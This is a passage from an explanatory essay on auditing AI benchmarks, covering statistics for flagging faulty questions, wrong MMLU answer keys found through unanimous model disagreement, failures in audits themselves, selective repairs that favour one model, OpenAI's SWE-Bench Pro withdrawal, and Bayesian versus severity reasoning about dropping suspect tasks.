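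A question is suspect if any of the study's three statistics is negative. The first is this item-total correlation. The second is the question's average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions, which treats each right or wrong answer as falling above or below a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale. The third, based on the scalability coefficient, compares how strongly the question is associated with all the others to the association expected by chance.

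For each of nine benchmarks, experts reviewed the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had real faults. One GSM8K question about the price of ice cream asked for a dollar amount, but the scoring script accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a safety benchmark, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

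A negative correlation doesn't prove a fault, because a benchmark that measures several abilities can contain sound questions that correlate negatively with each other. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since similar models make similar mistakes, which hide faults. If every model fails a question, its scores don't vary and can't be correlated with anything, so these statistics can't detect a wrong answer key that all the models contradict.

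### Twelve models against the answer key

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December 2026 in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance looked for wrong answer keys in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved.

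The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose neither the models' answer nor the key's. In one typical case, the keyed answer was that importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would lower both net exports and GDP. The models correctly answered that only net exports would fall. GDP doesn't change because the import adds as much to spending as it subtracts from net exports.

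Disagreement by all twelve models was therefore a good sign of a wrong key, but most wrong keys didn't produce it. Experts had already corrected 85 of the keys in MMLU-Redux, a revision from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those 85, or 40%. If they disagree with the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 158 in total, or 3% of the questions.

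Correcting the 63 keys would hardly affect a comparison of the twelve models, because each would gain the same 61 marks. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, notes that close comparisons depend on questions that some models get right and others get wrong. A newer model checked 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and flagged 60 of the keys as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. An evaluator who wants a reliable ranking should first check the questions on which models disagree.

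### Mistakes that models share

Models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI respondents answered medical questions. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of their unanimous answers were wrong, and on a fourth, meant for experts, 79% were. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the answer keys, but probably not all. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of them at least eight models chose the same answer. The newer model flagged 65 of the 107 keys and accepted the other 42.

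How much an evaluator should trust the models over the key depends on how often they share a mistake. Suppose 3% of keys are wrong and the models unanimously contradict 40% of those. In the MMLU preprint, at most six of more than 5,000 sound keys met unanimous disagreement, or about 0.1%. The probability that a disputed key is wrong is then:

(0.03 × 0.4) / (0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.001) = 0.93

On a harder test where the models share a mistake on 5% of the questions with correct answer keys, the probability falls to 0.20. Twelve more models trained on similar data would add little evidence.

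Outside evidence helps more. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that when the respondents were shown documents that contradicted their answer, they abandoned 14% to 27% of wrong unanimous answers but only 3% to 6% of right ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers.

An evaluator can therefore use agreement among models to choose which questions to check, but leave it to people to decide, using other sources, whether the answer key is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, the researchers flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and compared it with the original exam materials. They corrected two answer keys. The other flagged questions were hard, contained images, or referred to other questions the models couldn't see. If the researchers had adopted the models' answers, models would have received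 credit for wrong answers to hard questions.

### Audits can fail too

An audit is also a measurement, with assumptions of its own. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked five safety benchmarks using two small models. They edited the questions, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in substance, to see whether scores changed only when they should. They then recorded everything that went wrong in their own work and sorted it into five classes:

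| Class of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Edits that never reach the model | On two benchmarks, a change to the answer labels was missing from every prompt that the scorer used |
| Faulty extraction of answers | A script could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong |
| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's design | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype |
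| Wrong error bars | The analysis resampled original and edited questions separately, although they came in pairs |
| A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark | When swapping demographic groups changed none of a model's answers, the measure couldn't distinguish a fair model from a broken test |

One failure came from a repair. The new scoring code looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most probable next words. Usually neither was there, so the code defaulted to the more common answer, and changes of wording seemed to have no effect. Li and colleagues noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

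None of Li and colleagues' ten combinations of model and benchmark met their standard for a confirmed result. None could have, because two of the six checks they require were not yet fully in place, so this result isn't evidence for or against the benchmarks. The study also can't show how common these failures are, because it covered only two models and one set of code. But it does show why a list of final corrections isn't enough. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of each fault in the audit itself, including how they found it, what the wrong numbers looked like and whether a repair caused it.

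Reviewers can also flag sound tasks by mistake. Suppose 50 of 500 tasks are broken, and reviewers flag 90% of the broken tasks and 10% of the sound ones. They will flag 45 of each. If the flagged sound tasks are mostly difficult ones that reviewers mistook for impossible, dropping all 90 will make the benchmark easier.

### Convenient repairs

An audit that finds only real faults can still be unfair if it checks only the tasks that one model failed. Suppose two equally good models, X and Y, each pass 350 of 500 coding tasks. Fifty of the tasks have overly strict tests. Both models fail 15 of these, only X fails another 15, and only Y fails another 15. The developer of X audits only the tasks that X failed, finds the 30 with faulty tests and drops them.

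X's score is now 350 of 470 tasks, or 74.5%. Y passed 15 of the dropped tasks, so its score is now 335 of 470, or 71.3%. A full audit would have removed all 50 tasks and left both models at 73.3%.

*The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, at first looked for valid alternatives to its answer key by checking the rejected answers of only a few models, then judged this unfair to the rest. Checking all 18,866 distinct answers marked wrong was impractical, so it reviewed every one that occurred at least six times and re-scored every experiment with the longer key. A model whose correct answers are unusual can still lose marks, but the choice of which answers to check no longer depends on which model gave them.

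OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its own model o3 had not solved reliably. This would have been a serious problem if OpenAI had dropped the bad tasks and published a new ranking, but it recommended abandoning the test instead.

OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 drew a different complaint. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports that technology bloggers accused OpenAI of rejecting the benchmark as soon as a rival, Grok 4.5, had overtaken GPT-5.5 on it. The article is a weak source, compiled from posts on X and polished with AI. But OpenAI had an interest in dropping the benchmark. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding tool with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. The Stack reports that the withdrawal also coincided with the release of a new OpenAI model.

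In OpenAI's defence, other people had found serious faults in the benchmark months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the intended feature, and one required the model's code to be wrong. In May, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* covered the copying of solutions, which the data company Datacurve had found while promoting its own benchmark. For its own audit, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 tasks, or 1,430 reviews in all. If the withdrawal came immediately after the rival's result, OpenAI must have done most of this work beforehand.

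The early warnings also reflect badly on OpenAI, which kept recommending the benchmark for more than four months after the first one. The benchmark's faults are real whatever OpenAI's motives, which remain unclear. But OpenAI chooses which benchmarks to audit, so readers shouldn't assume that a test on which it leads is sound just because the company has announced no faults in it.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboards would publish their audit results, checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Selective repairs would then be easier to spot because readers could see which models gained from them.

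### Testing a repair

Mayo, who objected that Bayesians can justify almost any assignment of blame, has a stricter standard for evidence called severity. Under it, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Agreement with the data isn't enough, because people can search until they find a claim that agrees.

Suppose an evaluator's favourite model does badly on a coding benchmark. The evaluator compares its failures across 40 features of the tasks, such as length, programming language and source, and finds an unusually high failure rate on tasks from one software project. The evaluator concludes that this project's tests are broken and drops them. If each feature has an independent 5% chance of showing such a pattern by luck, the chance that at least one does is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The evaluator would probably have found a pattern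 like this even if every test were sound, so the claim that these tests are broken has not passed a severe test.

The evaluator needs new tasks from the same project to learn whether the pattern was luck. If the pattern persists, the tests may be broken, or the model may simply be bad at that project's code. Independent engineers could check the tests by running other correct solutions through them.

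But a severe test doesn't always require new data. Anyone who reads a scoring script that rejects "$7.00" can see the fault directly, and wouldn't have seen it in a sound script. Mayo likewise accepts the physicists' case against the mirror used to photograph the 1919 eclipse, though they based it on the disputed photographs themselves. New data are needed when a pattern in the scores suggested the repair and nothing else supports it.

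Bayesians allow old data to support a new hypothesis, as the food inspector's five positive strips supported her suspicion that the strips were bad. Suppose broken tests would produce the pattern with probability 0.9, and sound ones with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 18 whether the evaluator examined one feature or 40, so any caution has to come from the prior. If nobody had a reason to suspect this project, a prior of 0.01 gives a posterior of only 0.15. If one of its programmers had already complained about the tests, a prior of 0.5 gives 0.95.

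With the prior of 0.01, the Bayesian and Mayo would both tell the evaluator to investigate further before dropping the tasks. With the prior of 0.5, the Bayesian could drop them at once, while Mayo would still ask for a test independent of the search. Mayo's advice is safer if the evaluator chose 0.5 after seeing the pattern, because nobody can check what prior the evaluator would have chosen beforehand. A dated complaint is better evidence because other people can read it and judge how seriously to take it.

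The two approaches can also disagree after the new test. Suppose the engineers' inspection reports a fault, and such inspections detect broken tests 90% of the time and wrongly flag working ones 5% of the time. For Mayo, the claim that the tests are broken has now passed a fairly severe test. A Bayesian who started with a probability of 0.01 that the tests were broken would reach only 0.77, and might want a second inspection before discarding the tasks.

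Sometimes new data are unavailable, for instance because a developer has withdrawn the model. The repair then remains untested by Mayo's standard, but a company that has to choose a model this week can still act on a probability of 0.15 or 0.95 and accept the consequences if it is wrong. The maintainers of a public leaderboard have more reason to wait for a proper test, because they are deciding for readers with many different priors. In the meantime, they can show the scores with and without the disputed tasks.
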